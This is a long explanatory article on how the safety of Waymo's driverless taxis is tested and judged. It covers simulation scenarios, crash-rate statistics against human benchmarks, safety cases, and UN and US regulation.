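Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software. In 95% of cases, a group's score changed by no more than 1.5% of its scenarios for collisions and 0.6% for serious injury events. Groups average about 370 scenarios, so 1.5% is five or six of them. The scores are steady enough to compare with NIEON unless the result is close. But changes in individual scenarios can cancel out, so the score stays the same if five scenarios switch from pass to fail and five others switch from fail to pass.

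These tests cover only how the car responds to sudden moves by other road users. They leave out conflicts that the car itself starts, and sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately. They also weren't meant to test how the car handles a row of cones or a school bus with its stop arm out, so they don't cover the kinds of situation behind Waymo's most prominent failures since then, in freeway roadworks and at school buses. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes other scenario tests for basic driving skills, where such cases would belong.

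### 9.8 million combinations

Thirteen thousand is a tiny share of what could happen. If the van scenario has ten attributes, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's height and the angle of the sun, and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA scenarios took an average of about 13 minutes each. At that rate, one computer would need 241 years to run every combination once. A thousand computers would need 88 days, or 2.4 years to run each combination ten times. Waymo wants its collision-avoidance tests finished within several weeks of picking a candidate version. These combinations also cover only one scenario, and something could still go wrong at values between the five tested.

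Engineers therefore look for attributes they can drop. If a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it makes little difference whether the road has three lanes or five. They can also settle for testing every pair of values together at least once, which takes only a few dozen tests for ten attributes with five values each. This would reveal a fault triggered by darkness and rain together, but it could miss one that also requires a pedestrian in a black coat.

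Engineers can run only a limited number of tests, so next they have to decide which ones to run. In the table for the van scenario, the 5 m and 20 m tests could not show a difference between the car and the model driver, so more tests at those distances would be a waste. Waymo makes its model driver faster or slower and checks whether the number of collisions in each group of scenarios changes by a statistically significant amount. If it doesn't, engineers add scenarios to that group.

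Crash records and driving data also guide the choice of scenarios. Before Waymo launched in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians there as in suburban Chandler, Arizona. Skateboards and scooters passing close and fast were 17 times as common. Waymo added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

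Other methods use a program to search for dangerous scenarios. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses the simulated car's speed, turning and distance to others to predict when a collision is becoming likely, and concentrates further tests on those near misses. Searching can uncover dangers that nobody thought of, but the scenarios differ from one software version to the next, which makes regression testing harder. Flaky simulators can also mislead a search. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) examines this problem.

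To check its coverage, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road testing, each based on a moment when a test driver took over during a conflict that someone else had started. The scenario set had no equivalent for 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not included. Waymo added the missing scenarios and says that its set converges on a representative one, but a single review can't establish that. The claim would be much stronger if the share of missing cases fell to 10% and then 3% in the next two reviews.

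### Checking the simulator

Before each new driverless launch, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 of the scenarios on a test track with the same software. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. A car that is further ahead has braked later or less, so errors in this direction make the software look worse than it is.

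This check is sensible but has gaps. The car has to be able to hit its target without hurting anyone, so Waymo uses only soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. The scenarios with other vehicles, more than half of the set, have no such comparison. The criterion also compares only the total number of collisions. If the real car hits the mannequin in three scenarios and the simulated car hits it in five others, the simulator passes even though it missed all three real collisions. The comparison of positions would probably reveal some of these errors, but it only has to hold for a majority of runs.

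Another check is to run the same scenario in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as more reliable if both simulators produce it. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they share a simplification, such as giving every pedestrian the same gait.

Regulators increasingly rely on simulation results, so they need to know when a simulator is unreliable. A June 2026 proposal to amend the UN rules on automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. For instance, checking a simulator against mannequins at city speeds, as Waymo has done, does not establish that it can reproduce a lorry braking on a wet motorway.

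### One network instead of modules

In end-to-end driving, a single neural network turns camera images more or less directly into steering and braking. The van scenario and its pass criterion stay the same, since both concern only what the car does, but finding out why the car failed becomes harder. Huai and colleagues could isolate Apollo's planner because it receives its inputs as separate messages, whereas a fully end-to-end network has no such messages to record.

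Simulation also has to be much more realistic for an end-to-end network than for a separate planner. Engineers can test a separate planner by giving it a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 15 m ahead. An end-to-end network needs images, and if the simulated pedestrian's coat looks unlike any real fabric, the network may respond to the unrealistic texture.

Nolte and colleagues point out that small changes in a learned model's input can cause large changes in its output. If a car passes tests with a pedestrian 14 m and 16 m away, engineers would like to assume that it would also pass at 15 m. With a simple braking rule, they can show this from the formula. With a large network, they have much less reason to assume it, whether the network drives the whole car or only recognises pedestrians.

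An end-to-end network can produce the same steering each time it is given the same images, unlike a language model that picks its words partly at random. Osikowicz and colleagues used such a network in their CARLA tests, and the differences between runs nearly always began in the simulator. Updates are the larger difficulty. If engineers change only the planner of a modular system, they can reuse their tests of the perception software. Retraining a single network to handle school buses better could change how it responds to a pedestrian behind a van, so engineers have to run the old scenarios again, including those that seem unrelated to buses.

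## What millions of driverless miles prove

Scenario tests don't produce a crash rate, so someone has to count crashes and miles on real roads and compare the resulting rate with that of human drivers, the human benchmark. Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are rare. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven.

### Three divided by the mileage

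Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. Its true death rate could still be above zero, since even a fairly dangerous fleet can be lucky for a while. But we can calculate the highest death rate at which n miles without a death would still be plausible.

Let λ be the chance of a death in any one mile, and assume it is the same for every mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − λ, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ. For a tiny λ this is very nearly e^(−λn). Statisticians conventionally treat a result as implausible if it had less than a 5% chance, so we set e^(−λn) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λn = 3.0, or λ = 3/n. After n miles without a death, the death rate per mile is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

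Driving 3 million miles without a death shows only that a fleet's death rate is below one per million miles, a limit about 90 times the human rate.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. Google's fleet then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

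By the same reasoning, the requirement rises to 435 million miles for a fleet with one death and 578 million for a fleet with two. Showing that cars are only slightly safer than people takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Large differences are much easier to show. If the cars' true rate were 80% lower, they would have an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths.

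Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has collected most of its evidence by running a taxi service, after regulators allowed it on the road. Its fleet drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 16 months and 11 billion would take 55 years.

### Deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles

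By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the car, and it must have passed 275 million in early July. But the test requires 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo's cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes.

One of the two fatal crashes happened in January 2025, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. The other happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The motorcyclist was thrown into the path of another car and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. By that account the Waymo car did nothing obviously wrong, but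 Kalra and Paddock's test counts deaths regardless of fault.

At the human rate of 2013, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths, and a count of two is too close to that to support any conclusion. For a count of two, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 7.2 for the long-run average. Waymo's cars could therefore be much safer than that human rate or more than twice as dangerous. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate comparison for them.

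The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi because fatal crash rates vary widely between cities. On surface streets (all roads except freeways), drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston, according to a Waymo post reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific*. The comparison also makes Waymo look worse than it is, because the two rates are calculated differently. The national rate divides deaths by everyone's miles, whereas Waymo's rate divides the number of fatal crashes involving its cars by Waymo's miles alone. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles.

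In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The death came after the June cut-off, and Dallas is not one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison.

### Three serious crashes where 58 were expected

Injuries are common enough to compare with the benchmark. Waymo publishes the rates below for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta combined, regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts are calculated from its percentages. For example, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes, a 94.82% reduction, which implies a benchmark of 58 crashes and three for Waymo's cars.

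| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The interval for serious crashes comes from the count of three. A long-run average of 8.77 crashes over this mileage would give a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer, and an average of 0.62 would give a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. The plausible range is therefore 0.62 to 8.77 crashes, which is 1% to 15% of the expected 58, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. The calculation treats the benchmark as exact, so the range reflects only chance variation in Waymo's count.

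A few more serious crashes would not change the result much. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and lists it as unknown until it has the report. One crash that could be added happened in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026, when a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). With five serious crashes instead of three, the reduction would be 91%, and at least 80% at the low end of the interval.

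The evidence for single cities is much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. But the long-run average could be as high as three even when the count is zero, so the strength of each result depends on how many crashes the human benchmark predicts. In Los Angeles it predicts about ten, so Waymo's rate is at least 70% lower than the human rate. In Atlanta it predicts 1.9, so Waymo's rate could be more than one and a half times the human rate.

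The reduction also varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 88 rear-end crashes, against a predicted 169. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo wrote the crash descriptions, but it would be hard to get wrong which vehicle hit the other from behind.

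### The insurers' count

IIHS, the insurers' research institute, made its own comparison with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced the 1,692 records to 977 incidents. After the researchers also excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with a human driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car, 736 remained.

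Companies had to report even scratches, while human drivers often don't report much worse, so the three researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. When no two agreed, they discussed the case. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver. Waymo's cars had driven 50 million miles without a human driver, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

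| City | Waymo crashes | Miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin figure means very little because it rests on only two crashes, compared with 1.93 expected at the human rate. (The paper gives the difference as 3% and the IIHS press release as 4%, apparently because of rounding.) The Poisson interval runs from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. San Francisco's figure is more informative because it rests on 25 crashes, but its interval is still wide, from 4% to 58% below the human rate.

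Companies wrote the crash descriptions, and the researchers' reading of them is subjective. Waymo's driverless cars would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of the 308 crashes they left out. As a check, they looked for signs in the reports that police had been involved, and found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of those they had dismissed. If we count 16% of Waymo's dismissed crashes as reportable, its rate is still 44% below the human rate.

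The study also provides evidence on something the scenario tests would not reveal, which is whether the software brakes too readily and gets hit from behind. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than they ran into the back of a human-driven car. The uncertainty interval just includes no difference, so the safest conclusion is that Waymo's cars are probably not hit from behind more often than other cars.

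### San Francisco: 35% or 90%

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS found 35% fewer crashes there. Part of the gap exists because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. Teoh and colleagues found 0.31 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of 76%.

The rest comes mainly from the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes. If 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, dividing by 0.68 raises the IIHS figure to 1.87. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from geography. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city of San Francisco during the study. Waymo instead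 weights each part of the city by its share of Waymo's miles.

Such weights can have a large effect. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A fleet with one injury crash per million miles is 64% below the human average and 79% below the fair benchmark.

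Waymo's approach comes closer to estimating what would have happened if people had driven the same trips. But it depends more on modelling. Even a small district has easy and hard streets, and if Waymo's software tends to choose the easy ones, the weights don't correct for that. Waymo publishes the mileage and crash data behind the weights, so others can redo the calculation.

A deliberately harsh test is to compare Waymo's own injury rates, which include minor injuries that may not have been reported to the police, with the IIHS benchmarks, which are unweighted and not corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate is then 47% lower in San Francisco, 50% lower in Los Angeles, 58% lower in Phoenix and 63% lower in Austin. These figures are rough because the periods don't match. But Waymo's cars seem to be safer whichever benchmark is used, although the size of the difference varies.

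### Other ways the comparison could mislead

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary by city. Waymo made no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, and found reductions at least as large.

Another complication is that driverless taxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Six of those 31 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. If the rate for cars with passengers had applied to all 64 crashes, there would have been 29 such crashes instead of 21, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have been about 66% instead of 75%. So empty cars explain some of the benefit but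 not most of it. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

Time of day probably biases the comparison in the other direction, against Waymo. Waymo's main benchmark doesn't adjust for it because the mileage data are annual averages. The research described in CleanTechnica found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 am are 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and up to 6 times at weekends. Those hours make up about four times as large a share of Waymo's driving as of people's, so a benchmark that ignores the hour is probably too low. Compared with benchmarks matched by place and hour, Waymo still had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles.

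More than half of those avoided crashes, 189, fell between 8 pm and 4 am, when people are more often drunk or tired. The human benchmark includes these drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider the comparison legitimate, but add that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe". UN and EU rules refer to a competent and careful driver. Nobody records how many miles such people drive while sober and attentive, so there is no crash rate for them, and the mileage record can't show whether Waymo meets that standard.

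Waymo's cars are also newer than most. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re therefore compared liability claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those for human-driven cars built from 2018 to 2021, a kind of comparison CleanTechnica's writer saw no sign of. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these newer cars, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages. The insurers' trade association NAMIC still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs before insurers rate automated miles differently, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

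### Whose miles?

All these rates depend on mileage that Waymo reports voluntarily, but a small error would hardly change them. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%. The reduction would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its miles more than fivefold, and nothing suggests that it did.

The lack of mileage data from its competitors is a greater problem. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, 38 of them in 2023, but couldn't tell whether that was a lot without knowing how far the cars had driven. A company with a poor record has a reason to keep its mileage private, so the published results may well come from the safest operator. Tesla also blacks out the descriptions in its crash reports. In China, the robotaxi company Apollo Go says it has driven more than 118 million miles without a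 driver, but the government publishes no crash data.

Teoh and colleagues want US regulators to require mileage reports by month and place, with separate figures for driverless and supervised cars. They also recommend one record per crash, the injury scale that police already use, and a clear statement of who or what was driving just before the impact. The federal database doesn't distinguish a remote driver from a remote assistant. The researchers read every crash description by hand and call this unsustainable as fleets grow. Their data ended in December 2024, and they published in July 2026. By then Waymo had driven more than five times as many miles as the study covers.

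### Many versions, one total

The 3/n rule assumes that the chance of a crash stays the same from mile to mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, who says this means that the system and the way people use it must not change. Waymo regularly changes its software and keeps adding streets, so strictly speaking, each new version starts again from zero miles.

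Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool versions, and even manufacturers, when they evaluate features such as automatic emergency braking. Newer software also accounts for much of the total. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026. The results have also been steady. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) found 85% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer over 220 million. This is decent evidence that Waymo's process for releasing software has worked on average, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

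Crash counts can reveal a very bad software update within weeks, but they can miss a moderately bad one. At the pace of spring 2026, Waymo's fleet drives about 24 million miles in six weeks and has about 16 injury crashes. If an update on the road for that long doubled the crash rate, there would be about 32, and Waymo would almost certainly notice. If it raised the rate by a quarter, there would be about 20, but the fleet would have a 19% chance of reaching 20 or more even if the rate hadn't changed. Serious-injury crashes are far too rare to reveal a bad update in that time. Waymo has averaged one per 90 million miles, or about one every five months at that pace, so an update that tripled the rate could be replaced before anyone had reason to suspect it.

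New surroundings raise the same difficulty. The five areas get almost no snow, so the record doesn't show how the cars would do in a Boston winter. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles and where its cars entered closed lanes in 2026. According to Waymo's research, human drivers' rate of fatal crashes is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, so it would take more miles to show that the cars do better than humans on freeways.

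### Harm without a collision

On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US Route 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 100 feet past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to pass collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Understanding AI, which reconstructed the crash from Waymo's report, counts it among the company's biggest mistakes.

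This crash does not appear in Waymo's comparison, because it happened on a freeway and involved no contact with the Waymo. Waymo excludes crashes without contact because police databases of human crashes also leave out untouched vehicles. That keeps the comparison fair, but driverless cars may well cause such crashes more often than people do, since they stop in places where a human driver would keep going. The comparison does include crashes where someone hits a stopped Waymo.

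Crash counts also leave out how a car behaves after an impact. In Scottsdale in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard and ran over his foot at 4 mph. It then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. This counts as one crash with an injury in the statistics, just as it would have if the car had rolled off immediately.

OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) summarises press reports of cars that held up emergency services and traffic in San Francisco and Dallas, and of sudden braking that injured test drivers. Waymo's comparison leaves out these events because it counts only crashes in rider-only miles, which exclude miles with a test driver aboard. An ambulance delayed by a stalled robotaxi is therefore not counted, even if the patient dies. The 25 illegal passes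 of school buses that the Austin and Atlanta districts documented would have counted only if a car had hit someone, but the miles those cars drove were still included in the total by which Waymo divides its crashes.

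## From evidence to permission: safety cases, software updates and new cities

Crash statistics don't count delayed ambulances, and scenario tests don't measure how often each situation occurs on the road. Before driverless cars can carry passengers in a city, someone has to decide whether the combined evidence is enough. Companies, and increasingly regulators, do this with a safety case, which splits the claim that the cars are safe enough into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

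### A safety case for one city

The imaginary robotaxi from the sample ODD may drive on streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, but not on motorways, through active roadworks or in heavy rain. Its maker wants to run 100 of them without drivers. The top claim might be that 100 cars with software version 8, driving only within these operating limits, pose no unreasonable risk to people in this city. The claim includes the version, the operating limits and the number of cars because a change to any of them could make the evidence out of date.

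| Subclaim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: the cars stay inside their ODD | A boundary check on every street in the network; monitor alarms compared with weather and roadworks records | The monitor misses roadworks whenever the driving software does |
| Fallback: a car that can't continue stops in a tolerable place, and staff get it moving within ten minutes | Faults triggered on a test track; records of earlier stops | All the cars stop at once |
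| Tested behaviour: the cars avoid collisions at least as well as an attentive driver | 5,000 simulated scenarios, 60 of them repeated on a track | The scenarios contain no trams, and the city has trams |
| Monitoring: the company detects dangerous behaviour and restricts the cars within a day | Searches of logs in which engineers have planted known violations; practice withdrawals of the fleet | The search relies on the same software that overlooked the stop sign |

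Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Suppose the maker has records of 200 stops in which a car needed human help, and staff got 198 of the cars moving within ten minutes, but all the stops happened one at a time. If a power cut stops all 100 cars, and three remote assistants need two minutes per car, the last car waits 67 minutes, so the ten-minute claim is false even though the records are accurate. The maker can hire more assistants, change the software so that the cars need less help, or limit the claim to a smaller fleet. It could start with 15 cars, because the last one would then wait ten minutes.

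Doubts about the subclaims also add up. If each of the four has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Somebody has to judge the overall risk because nobody has reliable percentages of this kind, and Favarò and colleagues write that engineers cannot yet combine risks from such different sources into one number.

### UL 4600 and Waymo's twelve criteria

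Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that older industry standards concentrate on hazards engineers have already identified and assume that a human supervises the vehicle. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for vehicles without a human supervisor. It requires a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the maker keeps up to date throughout the product's life, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Both the maker and an independent assessor check this material against the standard.

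The safety case must cover everything that materially affects safety, including infrastructure, services and support processes. For a robotaxi, that would include remote assistance and the mobile network. The standard also lists topics for engineers to consider, but UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the lists as incomplete and the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". A company can therefore meet UL 4600 with a well-argued safety case for a car that later turns out to be dangerous.

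Waymo builds its safety case on twelve criteria, which it also uses to approve software releases. Some of the criteria concern the engineering process. Staff analyse hazards, look for ways to hack the cars, check that the system meets its written requirements, and rate software bugs by the worst harm they could plausibly cause. Any risk that stays above "very low" goes onto a list with a deadline.

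Other criteria concern the driving. They include the collision-avoidance tests against a model driver, a predicted crash rate, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and performance in situations that could cause severe injuries. Waymo also tracks how quickly its engineers find new situations of this last kind, since frequent discoveries suggest that many more remain. One criterion sets target rates for improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other vehicles. Another covers traffic rules and can use success rates per encounter, the figure that outsiders lacked for school buses. The last is monitoring in the field, with the power to suspend all or part of the service.

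As written, these criteria cover almost every failure that Waymo's cars have had in public. But Waymo doesn't publish the targets or the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the software release that led cars to pass school buses met the target for following traffic rules, or whether that target covered school buses.

The company sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them for a release that falls short. The expert responsible for each method then reports to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to the Safety Board. A separate team writes the safety case, so that engineers don't assess their own methods, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias.

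### Two UN instruments

The UN's forum adopted the global rules on 24 June 2026 as two instruments, both of which require a safety case. They contain the same technical requirements but become law in different ways, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries approve types of vehicle and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, write such rules into their own law.

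Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

Under both instruments, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning fixed procedures for finding hazards, approving changes and dealing with problems. Internal and external auditors check this system periodically. They might ask who can take the fleet off the road at three in the morning. The manufacturer then submits a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Authorities can question the evidence and demand demonstrations or more tests, as Sidley noted of the draft. Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer must update its list of hazards with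 what it learns from monitoring them.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the standard of a "competent and careful human driver". UNECE's proposed guidance would let a manufacturer apply this standard using a model driver or rules of good behaviour. Two model drivers can give different results. In the van scenario, a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. A model driver who starts braking after 0.75 seconds, at 8 m/s², stops after 13.75 m, but one who starts after a full second needs 16.25 m and hits the pedestrian. A car that hit the pedestrian no faster than the second driver did would pass under the second model but fail under the first.

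Authorities are still working out how to apply the rules. In a September 2026 list of problems on GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom noted that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and some instructions have no matching requirement. Japan wants to discuss end-to-end networks, whose decisions are hard to reproduce or to explain after an accident. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

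Software updates are awkward for any system that approves a vehicle before sale, because if an authority had to re-examine the car after every change, a fix to how it behaves around school buses could wait for months. In October the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its AI models, including how it tests and releases changes, so that each new model would not need its own approval. That would be much faster, but the authority would be relying on the company's process when a particular update goes wrong.

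### Permission in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the federal government mostly acts through recalls, after a safety defect has appeared. Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval to send out the faulty software release of August 2025 or the repair.

Recalls work best for specific faults, such as driving into closed lanes. Koopman notes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that regulators do not usually recall a car that crashes more often than others if no one can identify the reason. He imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The streets might become more dangerous, but there would be no single defect to repair.

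States can step in earlier. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use. It can also restrict or suspend them, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo on freeways in 2026. In Texas, by contrast, authorities asked Waymo to suspend service around schools, and Waymo refused.

The United States voted for the global rules but doesn't have to adopt them. A member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start its national process for adopting a rule, but can then give written notice that it cannot adopt it, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't adopt the text. Federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, like a maximum stopping distance, and a safety case doesn't meet either requirement. NHTSA is instead updating its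 voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

Two bills in Congress would go further. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, would define the ODD in federal law and contains a section on safety cases, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would also replace much of the current state-by-state regulation with a federal framework.

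The *Stay in Your Lane Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, would require each manufacturer to define its ODD, send the definition to NHTSA, publish the same text on its website and make sure that its system never operates outside the ODD. Manufacturers that broke the last rule could face civil penalties. The bill's wording covers any system that steers and controls speed continuously, so it would also apply to Level 2 cars with a human driver. It was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Stay in Your Lane Act*, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

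Publication alone would help, because anyone could look up a system's ODD. It is still unclear, for example, whether Waymo's excluded freeway roadworks in 2026. But manufacturers would choose their own limits, and NHTSA would have no power under the bill to reject them. A company that feared penalties could declare an ODD so wide that its cars could hardly leave it. The bill counters this by defining the ODD as conditions in which the system works "safely", with no more than an "inconsequential risk", though somebody would have to prove that the risk was greater.

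The ban on leaving the ODD is also stricter than engineers would write it, because the bill allows no time for a fallback. In the earlier example of the broken-down van, the car would break the rule as soon as the van's driver stepped onto the motorway.

### When old evidence still counts

A safety case covers one version of the software in one set of conditions, and both keep changing. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company repeats its readiness review before safety-relevant software updates and before deploying in new areas or with new vehicles. The company combines tests of the new version with road data from earlier versions, as long as those data are still relevant, which is difficult to judge.

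For a new city, an engineer can start by splitting the old record by condition and weighting it again. Suppose a fleet has driven 18 million miles in dry weather with nine injury crashes, and 2 million miles in rain with two. That is 0.5 crashes per million miles in the dry and 1.0 in rain. In a new city where 40% of the miles are wet, the prediction would be

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.7 crashes per million miles,

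compared with 0.55 in the old city. But the rate for rain comes from only two crashes, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 3.6. Even if the dry rate were exact, the prediction for the new city could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.7. The old city had little rain, so this uncertainty hardly mattered there.

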